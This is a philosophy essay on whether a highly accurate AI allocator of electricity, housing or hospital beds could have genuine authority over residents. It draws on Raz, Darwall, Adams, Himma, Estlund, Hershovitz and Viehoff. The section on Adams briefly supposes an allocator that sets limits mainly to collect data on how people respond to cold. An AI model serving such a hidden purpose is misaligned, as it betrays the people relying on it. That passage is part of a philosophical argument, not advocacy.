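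Star and Delmas prefer a very broad notion of authority. They take the problem of authority to be how someone can be subject to directives that originate outside herself, and they count facts as sources of directives. On their view, another person's pain directs anyone who can help to do so. An accurate allocator could easily have authority in this sense. But saying that something has this kind of authority doesn't imply that anyone does wrong by ignoring it. If "authority" covers a reliable alarm clock, we need another word for what the sergeant has, and whether the allocator has that too remains an open question.

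### Ruth's knee and Daniel's heating

The allocator may issue orders that concern only Ruth's welfare. Suppose it orders her to do twenty minutes of exercises every day until her knee operation. She exercises six days a week if she treats the order as binding, but only four if she treats it as advice. Suppose also that six days is best for her, that skipping exercises won't lengthen anyone's wait for treatment, and that she doesn't much care about choosing her own exercises. Then following the order serves her better than judging for herself.

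If she skips Tuesday's exercises to watch a film, she may regret it, but it is hard to name anyone she has wronged. Her sister might be annoyed that she was careless about her health. The allocator has no grounds for complaint, however accurate its forecast about her knee was. This case closely resembles Darwall's retirement example, and his verdict seems correct.

Suppose that, on the evening when the allocator limited Ruth to 35 units and her neighbours to 32.5 each, the wiring meant that anything she took above her limit came out of Daniel's supply. She draws 45, so he gets 22.5 and his bedroom goes cold. She has done something wrong, and Daniel can demand that she stop, resent what she did and decide whether to forgive her. Leila can blame Ruth too, but she cannot forgive her on Daniel's behalf.

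To find out to whom Ruth owes this duty, we can ask who could release her from it. If Daniel goes away for the weekend and tells her to take 10 of his units, she seems to do nothing wrong by drawing 45, provided that Leila has no claim to the spare power. But another private cannot excuse a soldier from his push-ups. Ruth apparently owes the duty to Daniel, and she learned from the allocator how much of the supply is his.

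### Whether a duty to Daniel is enough

Perhaps the order makes no difference to what Ruth must do, since she would have had to leave Daniel his fair share anyway. We can test this with the earlier case, in which she can prove that the allocator is mistaken and that her fair share is 40. A duty to take no more than her fair share would not require her to stop at 35.

But Daniel has planned his evening around the published limits. If Ruth draws 40 without warning, he gets 27.5 units instead of the 32.5 he was counting on. He could reasonably complain that she should have reported the mistake and kept to 35 until someone corrected it. She would then owe Daniel a duty to stop at 35 because the allocator had set that limit, even though the limit was wrong.

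Raz could probably accept this as a case of authority, since he requires that people have a duty to obey but not that the authority be entitled to hold them to account. Adams agrees that people need not owe their deference to the authority, but insists that an authority must have the standing to demand it. For Darwall, people are answerable to whoever has authority over them, so a duty owed to Daniel would not give the allocator authority.

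An old table of limits in the hallway would have produced the same duty if the neighbours had been relying on it, which weakens the case for calling this authority. The allocator's accuracy gives them a reason to rely on it instead of the table, but the duty comes from their reliance. Who holds the claim also matters in practice. If Ruth owes her restraint to her neighbours, the three of them can agree to go back to equal shares whenever they like, and the allocator has no ground for complaint. If the allocator had its own right to their obedience, they would need its permission, or at least a reason strong enough to override its claim.

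### Whether an AI could demand and blame

A machine can easily produce words of blame. After the evening when Daniel's bedroom went cold, the allocator could send Ruth a message saying that she had let her neighbour down. The message would be true and might make her feel guilty. But a recording could deliver the same message, and if Ruth owed anyone an apology, she would owe it to Daniel.

Darwall holds that anyone who makes a demand presupposes that both parties are free and rational agents who share a basic authority to make claims on each other. Whoever makes a demand must therefore be open to demands in return. If the allocator is not such an agent, it lacks this basic authority, however good its record is.

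Becoming such an agent would not be enough either. Adams describes strangers who tell smokers in the street to stop smoking. The strangers are right about the health risks, and they are persons like anyone else, but a smoker may well ask what right they have to give orders. An AI system that was a person might be able to demand that people not mistreat it, as Daniel can demand that Ruth leave him his electricity, but that would not entitle it to order Ruth to exercise her knee.

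It is also unclear how people could hold the allocator answerable in return. If it miscalculates and Leila's pipes freeze, engineers can adjust it, but they could do the same to a boiler, which is not answerable to anyone. If the council pays for the pipes, then the council has answered for the damage. In *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, Tasioulas discusses the proposal to replace judges with AI systems and argues that something valuable is missing when nobody can answer for a particular decision. A human judge commits herself to following the law, to deciding cases in accordance with it, and to a particular decision as the one it requires, so she can take responsibility for that decision. Tasioulas thinks an AI tool cannot do this because it cannot stand back from its options, weigh them and commit itself to one.

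That claim about machines is less secure than his claim about value. He applies it to the systems he knows and to future ones that would pursue whatever goals people gave them. In a footnote he asks why a truly superintelligent system would not recognise the force of objective values. If one did, and could revise its aims accordingly, he would have much less reason to deny that it could answer for its decisions.

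### The worth of having someone answer

Tasioulas holds that answerability is valuable in itself, and he points out that a losing litigant may still value having had a judge who stood behind the decision. He criticises the legal scholar Eugene Volokh, who regards a judge's oath and sense of responsibility as means to fair and sound results, and thinks people could do without them if machines produced better results. Against Volokh, Tasioulas cites the psychologist Mandeep Dhami, who reports that offenders she worked with preferred a human judge even though they knew a human might make more errors. This is modest evidence, since the offenders might also have hoped for sympathy. Tasioulas himself mentions a study of the American asylum system, in which cases were assigned to judges at random and one judge admitted 5% of applicants while another admitted 88%. Both judges could answer for their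 decisions, but that would be little comfort to an applicant assigned to the first. Tasioulas accepts that greater accuracy may sometimes outweigh answerability.

Answering for a decision also requires giving the reasons that actually led to it. Tasioulas describes a system that learned to tell wolves from huskies by checking for snow in the photograph. Suppose the allocator lowers Ruth's limit because of an equally irrelevant pattern, and a second program then writes her a letter about her neighbours' need for heat. The letter might give a good reason for the lower limit, but if Ruth disputed it, she would be arguing against a reason that had played no part in the decision.

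Defenders of such systems can reply that people choose the data, the design and the uses, so there is always someone to hold responsible. Tasioulas agrees, but thinks this responsibility is of a different kind from a judge's. An official who approves a system answers in a general way to everyone it affects, while a judge answers to the person in front of her for her decision about him.

How much this matters depends on the decision. General responsibility seems sufficient for an evening's electricity limit, because few residents would want a hearing about theirs. But if Ruth is ordered to leave her home of thirty years, she can reasonably want someone to consider her case and explain the result to her. A signature alone would not provide this. An official who approved 200 such orders in an eight-hour day would have less than two and a half minutes for each, and could hardly vouch for them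 all.

### Standing from neighbours or an institution

The allocator does not need standing of its own to pass on someone else's demand. When a landlord's software sends a reminder about the rent, the tenant answers to the landlord. Daniel could likewise ask the allocator to warn Ruth whenever she cuts into his supply. The warning would convey his demand, and Ruth would wrong him by ignoring it.

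A city council could turn a good reason to follow the allocator's limits into a duty to obey them. Darwall accepts unequal authority, such as a government's, if its justification starts from people's equal standing. Peter quotes his suggestion that we ask which unequal claims anyone could sensibly accept, or no one could reasonably reject. She adds that, on this view, an elected government can have authority because elections make citizens answerable to one another. If the council has this kind of authority over electricity and adopts the allocator's limits, Ruth is answerable to the council if she exceeds them, and the council is answerable to her for mistakes in them. The allocator's reliability also matters here, because residents could reasonably reject a scheme that used an inaccurate system or gave them no way to appeal.

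Peter thinks answerability is most important when expertise cannot settle a question. Two people in a dispute can appoint an arbitrator and hold each other to the result without believing it is correct. Ruth and the family of five could appoint the allocator as their arbitrator to decide who gets her flat. If it chose the family, she would owe it to them to leave, because she had agreed with them to accept the result. If she had never agreed, someone would have to show that she could not reasonably refuse such an arrangement, and a long record of accurate forecasts would not be enough to show that.

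Peter adds that a body can lose its legitimacy by ignoring sound expertise that is available, even if people are properly answerable to one another. If a council kept an allocator known to leave the sick without heating, even though a clearly better one was ready, it might lose its authority over their electricity.

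## Himma, Estlund and Hershovitz: greater competence gives no right to command

Darwall's objection depends on a contested view of what makes a demand valid. Himma, Estlund and Hershovitz also deny that competence makes anyone a ruler, but don't rely on that view. Himma argues that even a perfect guide to morality would add no duty to those we already have. Estlund disputes the inference from knowing better to being in charge, and Hershovitz looks at the positions through which people come to have authority.

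### Himma's perfect guide

Himma (2007), in *Just 'Cause You're Smarter than Me*, distinguishes two readings of the normal justification thesis and rejects both. The thesis can be read as practical advice about when a person should let someone's orders replace her own judgment, or as a condition for a state's right to rule.

Suppose Ruth wants only what is best for herself. Himma thinks she should give the allocator's orders great weight but keep the final say, provided that she benefits as much as she would by giving it up. Giving it up would reduce her autonomy, and she has no reason to accept that loss for benefits she can get without it. Patients with serious illnesses often behave this way when they check a general practitioner's recommendations against recent research.

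He allows exceptions. If Ruth knew that the allocator was infallible about her interests and always sincere, or that she was hopeless at judging them herself, she might be wise to obey without weighing anything. How often people are close enough to these extremes is an empirical question, which he leaves open. This matters for very capable systems, because a user who cannot follow a system's reasoning is a poor judge of when to overrule it. On this reading, a wider gap in ability strengthens the case for deferring.

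The thesis does not turn that case into a moral duty. Himma argues that people have moral duties about how they behave, not about their private attitudes, so Ruth could keep to her limit while regarding it as one consideration among many. Raz agrees that the law requires only conduct. If the thesis makes accepting the allocator's authority only permissible, it gives Ruth no reason to do so.

Himma thinks a state's right to rule has to explain why it may punish people. If a neighbour's child steals from Ruth, he wrongs her, but she may not punish him. His parents may, and Himma's explanation is that the child owes them a duty to do what they say because they say it. For a state to be legitimate, its citizens would have to owe it a similar duty.

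He then imagines an authority that is infallible about morality and always directs what morality requires. People would have to do everything it directed, but only because morality already required it. If an allocator is right on 90 evenings out of 100, there is still a question about what Ruth should do on the other 10. If engineers made it perfect, there would be no such evenings, and so no occasion on which a duty to obey could require more of her than her existing duties did. The allocator's orders would be perfect evidence of what she ought to do, but they would not be the source of her duty to do it.

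This argument works best where there is one right answer before anyone gives an order. A law requiring people to drive on the right seems to create a new duty. Himma replies that a driver on the wrong side does wrong by endangering people who expect her to follow the law, and that it matters who issued the law only because others will conform to it. That seems correct, but Raz could accept it and say that someone who can change people's duties by announcing a rule that others will follow has exactly the power he is trying to explain.

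### Coercia and Consentia

Himma also compares two imaginary countries whose citizens are equally fallible. In Coercia, officials enact exactly what right reason requires, but they despise their subjects as an inferior race and never listen to them. The subjects would overthrow them if they could. In Consentia, elected officials judge no better than the citizens, but they consult the citizens and have their support. If satisfying the thesis is sufficient for legitimacy, Coercia is legitimate, while Consentia does not satisfy it.

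The example is effective, but Coercia has several faults at once. If an allocator replaced Coercia's officials, it might issue the same perfect laws without contempt for anyone. Some people would then find the regime much less objectionable, though they would still have no way to raise a grievance. Hershovitz had made a similar point about procedure in 2003.

Himma adds that the thesis sets no limits on what an authority may regulate or how it may enforce its rules. A sufficiently reliable state could ban French kissing, if right reason happened to forbid it, or execute people for parking by fire hydrants. Raz can answer the kissing example with his independence condition. He can answer the hydrant example by saying that the thesis concerns only the duty to obey a parking rule, not the permission to punish people who break it. This reply is reasonable, but it means that no record of setting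 good limits could by itself entitle the council to fine Ruth for exceeding one.

Himma also does not think that an authority must be more reliable than its subjects. Suppose Ruth, Daniel and Leila agree to follow the old table of limits in the hall and to let the building's manager enforce it, and each knows that the others have agreed. If the agreement is fair, each gives something up in reliance on the others, and the manager applies the table in good faith for the right reasons, the agreement seems to bind all three, even though Leila's own estimate of her share is more accurate than the table's. Raz would answer that such agreements are generally binding only when something like his own test is met.

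### The expert/boss fallacy

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), David Estlund grants that political questions have right answers and that some people know those answers better than others, claims that other opponents of rule by the wise sometimes deny. He objects to the inference that those who know better have authority over everyone else. He calls this the expert/boss fallacy, and his reply to the expert is "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?"

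The reply points out a gap in the argument but doesn't show that the gap can't be filled. Estlund thinks the missing part is a justification acceptable to every qualified point of view, meaning every view that isn't too unreasonable to count. Proposals to give power to a particular group of experts tend to fail this requirement. Even if education improves political judgment, for instance, educated people may share biases that cancel the improvement, and someone can reasonably suspect this without being able to prove it. Residents could have a similar suspicion about the allocator if engineers had trained it on records from years when the city neglected its poorer districts. Under Estlund's requirement, a reasonable suspicion of this kind would count against giving the allocator power even if it were false.

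Competence still matters to Estlund. He defends democracy partly because, in terms everyone can accept, it tends to make better decisions than a random procedure would. Competence can also help explain why someone would be wrong to reject an authority. In his example, a flight attendant trying to help the injured after a plane crash tells a passenger to do as she says, and he refuses. Estlund thinks the passenger ought to have agreed, so his refusal has no effect and he is under her authority as if he had consented. Estlund calls this normative consent.

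Ruth might be in the passenger's position during a power failure, if the allocator were directing residents to keep a hospital running and no one else could direct them. Its competence would matter then because lives would depend on a quick, coordinated response. It would be much harder to show that she was wrong to refuse it authority over her home. Even if the allocator had an equally large advantage in matching families to flats, that would not make her refusal wrong.

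Raz does not commit the simple form of the fallacy, since his argument starts from how well Ruth would act on her own reasons, not from how much the allocator knows. But Estlund could still ask why the ability to improve Ruth's conduct would put the allocator in charge of her. Owens likewise doubts that an authority's greater wisdom completely removes the sting of being commanded.

### Chefs, teachers and parents

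Someone may be in charge because of the position she holds. Hershovitz (2010), in *The Role of Authority*, criticises the service conception for giving authority a single characteristic function. He argues that authority has no such function, and that even if it did, being able to perform it would not be enough to establish authority. He instead bases authority on roles such as chef, teacher and parent, and argues that justifying it requires justifying the practices that contain these roles.

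In a restaurant kitchen, for example, a customer who cooks better than the head chef can't give the cooks orders, even though the food might improve if they obeyed her. The head chef can, because she holds a position with that power. She has to be competent, but she doesn't have to be the best cook, and a sous-chef who knows more about fish still has to poach it when she tells him to.

Holding a position does not give someone a right to command if the practice it belongs to is indefensible. An overseer on a slave plantation also held a recognised role, and may have performed it efficiently, but the people he commanded had no duty to obey him. Hershovitz therefore needs an account of which practices are justified, and that account will presumably depend partly on their results. A defender of Raz may say that kitchens have head chefs because cooks do better work under them, which sounds like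 the service conception.

The two views still make different comparisons. Raz asks whether each cook would act better on his own reasons by following the chef, so the answer may vary from cook to cook. On a view about practices, we ask whether it makes sense to organise a kitchen this way. If it does, the chef's authority can extend to cooks who would have chosen better dishes. Similarly, Leila might be bound by limits less accurate than her own estimates if the street had good reason to give one allocator the job of setting everyone's limits.

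### A system that nobody invited

Suppose residents begin receiving orders from a system that no institution in the city has installed. The system is right on 95 evenings out of 100, compared with the allocator's 90, and the residents know this. On Monday it orders Ruth to draw no more than 38 units and her neighbours no more than 31 each.

On Estlund's view, the newcomer's better record does not explain what would make it the boss. On Hershovitz's view, it holds no position, like the customer in the kitchen. Raz can also deny that it has authority, because Ruth would act worse by following it alone, even though it is the more accurate system. If Daniel and Leila keep to the allocator's limits of 32.5 units each and only Ruth obeys the newcomer, the total is 103 units, which exceeds the supply of 100, and all three lose power.

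That reason doesn't apply when coordination doesn't matter. The newcomer might order Ruth to unplug an old heater that could start a fire in Leila's flat. Ruth already has a duty not to endanger Leila, and the system is a better judge of wiring than she is. Raz can repeat his reply to Darwall here, because once Ruth has read the message, she knows the heater is dangerous and doesn't need an order.

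So all three can agree that the first messages bind nobody, but they may disagree later. Suppose residents notice the newcomer's record, and by spring nine households in ten are keeping to its limits. It now has de facto authority over the grid, and if it passes Raz's other tests, Raz has little reason to deny that its orders bind Ruth. Yet nobody appointed it, and perhaps nobody can remove it. Hershovitz's approach doesn't require an appointment, since many practices grow out of custom, but it does require asking whether people should have *this* practice. That seems the better question, because the newcomer could have become popular entirely because its early limits were good, and those limits are little evidence of what will happen when residents want to change its goals.

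### Two allocators that disagree

Competence is even less help when two systems have the same amount of it. Suppose a rival is exactly as accurate as the allocator. One evening they issue these orders:

| | Ruth | Daniel | Leila | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The allocator | 35 | 32.5 | 32.5 | 100 |
| The rival | 30 | 40 | 30 | 100 |

Either set of limits will keep the power on if everyone follows it. But if Daniel follows the rival while Ruth and Leila follow the allocator, they draw 107.5 units and the power fails. Of the eight ways the three households could choose between the systems, three lead to a blackout. The households could satisfy both sets of orders by keeping to the lower figure in each column, which would waste 7.5 units. But Ruth cannot obey both systems if the allocator orders her to hand her keys to the family of five and the rival orders her to hand them to a nurse.

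Each system might satisfy the normal justification thesis compared with Ruth's unaided judgment, but she can't have a duty to obey both about the keys. Raz's best answer is that at most one of them is likely to be effective. If most residents already follow the allocator, it can coordinate them and the rival can't. His 2006 wording also helps, because it compares following a directive with whatever the person would otherwise do. If Ruth would otherwise follow the allocator, switching to an equally accurate rival would not improve her conduct. If the city is evenly split, Raz can say that neither system yet has authority over the grid.

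This answer is consistent, but giving it means conceding that something other than competence determines which system people should obey. A defender of Raz may think the concession harmless. A traffic rule can owe its authority to the accidents it prevents, even though the choice between driving on the left and the right is arbitrary. Similarly, the benefits of an allocator could be the reason for having one, even if chance determined which one the city got.

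The comparison is less convincing when how people came to follow a system matters in itself. If the rival's owners gained their lead by giving free heaters to anyone who promised to follow their system, the lead would determine which system could prevent blackouts, but not whether the owners should have power over households that had refused the offer.

### Giving an allocator a job

For "allocator" to be a role like that of head chef, the city would need not only a machine that produces good figures but also shared rules among residents about which system has the job, what it may decide, who can correct or replace it, and what a household should do when it thinks a limit is wrong. Residents would also need good reason for the arrangement, and its burdens would have to be fair. Agreement is one way to establish a role. Owens (2026) notes in *Authority and Agreement* that many liberals think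 social authorities can bind only people who have agreed to obey them.

How much reliability would add to the justification depends on the job. Suppose the street has 20 blackouts each winter when households decide for themselves, 3 when they all keep to the old table in the hall, and 1 when they all keep to the allocator's limits. Then 17 of the 19 blackouts they avoid by following the allocator are due to having shared limits, and only 2 to having better ones. This count omits fairness, and the allocator may also divide the power more fairly than the table does. For hospital beds, most of the case for using an allocator would probably rest on its accuracy, because a waiting list that everyone follows is worth little if it puts the wrong patients first.

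In either case, reliability is a reason for having the role and giving it to a competent system. It doesn't provide the rules for correcting and replacing that system, or show that residents have accepted those rules.

### Adams's four conditions

Adams focuses on the relationship between the person who commands and the person who obeys. The person who obeys puts her interests partly in the commander's hands, and the commander has demanded that she do so. Adams thinks this relationship is acceptable only if it meets four conditions, which are jointly sufficient for authority. The table applies them to Ruth's evening limit.

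| Condition | What it requires | The uninvited system | The allocator, as the council's instrument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | Ruth already has a duty important enough to override her right to decide for herself | Met, if she must leave her neighbours their share | Met, on the same assumption |
| Precedence | She is more likely to fulfil that duty by following the orders than by using her own judgment | Not met while her neighbours follow another system | Met, if its limits are better than her estimates and her neighbours keep to theirs |
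| Acceptance | Whoever commands understands and accepts the responsibility of commanding | Not met if nobody stands behind the orders | Met, if the council takes responsibility |
| Trustworthiness | Whoever commands is competent and committed to the right reasons, to a degree that matches Ruth's vulnerability | Competent, but its commitment is unknown | Depends on how well the council's rules protect residents |

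The precedence condition is essentially Raz's test, restricted to duties. The duty condition excludes authority over matters such as Ruth's knee exercises, where following orders might be good for her but she has a right to choose. Adams adds this condition partly because critics worry that the service conception would give personal trainers, cooking instructors and reliable computers authority over people.

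Adams illustrates the conditions with two friends who find badly injured hikers far from help. One is a doctor, and the other will fulfil his duty to help the hikers better by following her instructions. If she accepts responsibility and is trustworthy, he has to do as she says. But if she is mainly interested in studying hiking injuries, he should check her instructions against his own judgment, however skilled she is. An allocator that set limits mainly to collect data about how people respond to cold would fail the conditions for the same reason, even if most of its limits were good.

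Nobody had appointed the doctor, so an uninvited system could in principle have authority in an emergency. The obstacle would be accepting responsibility for its orders. In Owens's example, the soldier can refer anyone who complains about the confiscated car to the officer, who has taken responsibility for the act. If an uninvited system orders Ruth to shut off a pump and Leila's cellar floods, Ruth can show Leila the message, but there may be nobody she can refer the complaint to.

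Adams argues that accepting responsibility is a condition of having authority, against the objection that it is only part of using authority well. Parents can lose their powers over a child by abusing him, so it is not unusual for a power to depend on accepting the duties that come with it. A government that recognised no responsibility to its citizens might still publish good rules for storing dangerous chemicals. People would have to store the chemicals safely, and the rules would be a good guide to doing so, but Adams denies that the government could demand their deference.

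Adams applies the conditions to an institution as a whole, not to each official. An unreliable clerk's orders can still bind people if the system around her is trustworthy. This suggests that the allocator itself need not understand responsibility if the council does and has arranged for complaints to reach someone who can act on them.

### The value of control

In a draft paper, *Authority and Control*, Viehoff (2025) proposes conditions that are easier to meet. A's orders bind B if it is valuable for A to control B's actions simply by telling her what to do, B has reason to help realise that value, and no other reason defeats this one. The value may be to A, to B or to someone else.

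Control in this sense is more than having people do the right thing. When diners complain that the fish is bland, a head chef can change it and adjust the other dishes to suit. She could not plan this way if each cook followed her orders only when he agreed with them. An allocator might similarly move patients between wards as ambulances arrive, and reverse some of the moves ten minutes later. The benefit comes from being able to adjust the whole plan, so nurses who second-guess individual orders reduce it even when they are right. Viehoff can therefore explain why mistaken orders can bind even subjects who are able to spot the mistakes.

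The account handles the test cases well. If one system already coordinates the street, giving a second one control would have little value and would probably do some harm. If two rivals are equally good, it is valuable for one of them to have control, but not for both. Reliability matters because control by an incompetent system would be less valuable, but speed, clear orders and other people's cooperation matter too.

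Viehoff separates whether an order binds from whether anyone may object to the relationship behind it, and calls authority "legitimate" only if nobody subject to it has a moral objection to it. Raz uses the word differently. The distinction helps with another of Estlund's examples, in which a dictator kills ten innocent people whenever his ministers disobey his small child. The ministers ought to do what the child says, and Raz's test seems to imply that the child has legitimate authority. For Viehoff, the child's orders settle what the ministers ought to do, but the arrangement wrongs the ministers. A company could gain the same kind of control over Ruth by threatening to cut off a clinic unless residents followed its system.

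### Whether the critics ask too much

The example of the child may make this concept of authority seem too broad. Raz acknowledged in 2006 that his account is thin and might appear too thin. Viehoff argues, in a defence that also works for Raz, that critics have built demanding moral conditions into a concept that doesn't contain them. Parents have authority over children for the children's own good, whether or not the children have a moral duty to obey. A footballer who decides to play as a cog in the team's machine lets the coach's instructions settle where he runs. He would wrong no one by deciding to play as a brilliant individualist instead, but until he does, the instructions bind him.

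On this view, Himma is wrong to expect authority to explain punishment, since the coach has authority without any right to fine the player or lock him up. Adams is wrong to require a prior duty. Darwall's financial adviser lacks authority simply because her client isn't rationally required to maximise his returns. He may prefer to avoid unethical companies or to own a few shares in his favourite football club.

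The defence succeeds against the claim that anything called authority must include a right to punish. It defends Raz's whole position less well, because Raz also held that what a legitimate authority validly requires becomes a person's duty, even if she previously had only sufficient reason to do it. Viehoff suggests that by "duty" Raz may mean only that the directive is binding. If so, the allocator could have authority over Ruth in roughly the way the coach has authority over the player, and she might be able to end it by changing her plans.

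That would not be enough for an electricity supply. Viehoff accepts that political and legal authority can't be optional in this way, because a state could not settle disputes if people could opt out whenever they lost. So the thinner concept makes it easier for the allocator to have authority over people who have chosen to work with it, such as the nurses on a ward. To bind a resident who has made no such choice, the council still has to show that she has a reason to accept the allocator's control, and that she would still have this reason if she changed her mind. For the evening limit, that reason could be her duty to her neighbours.
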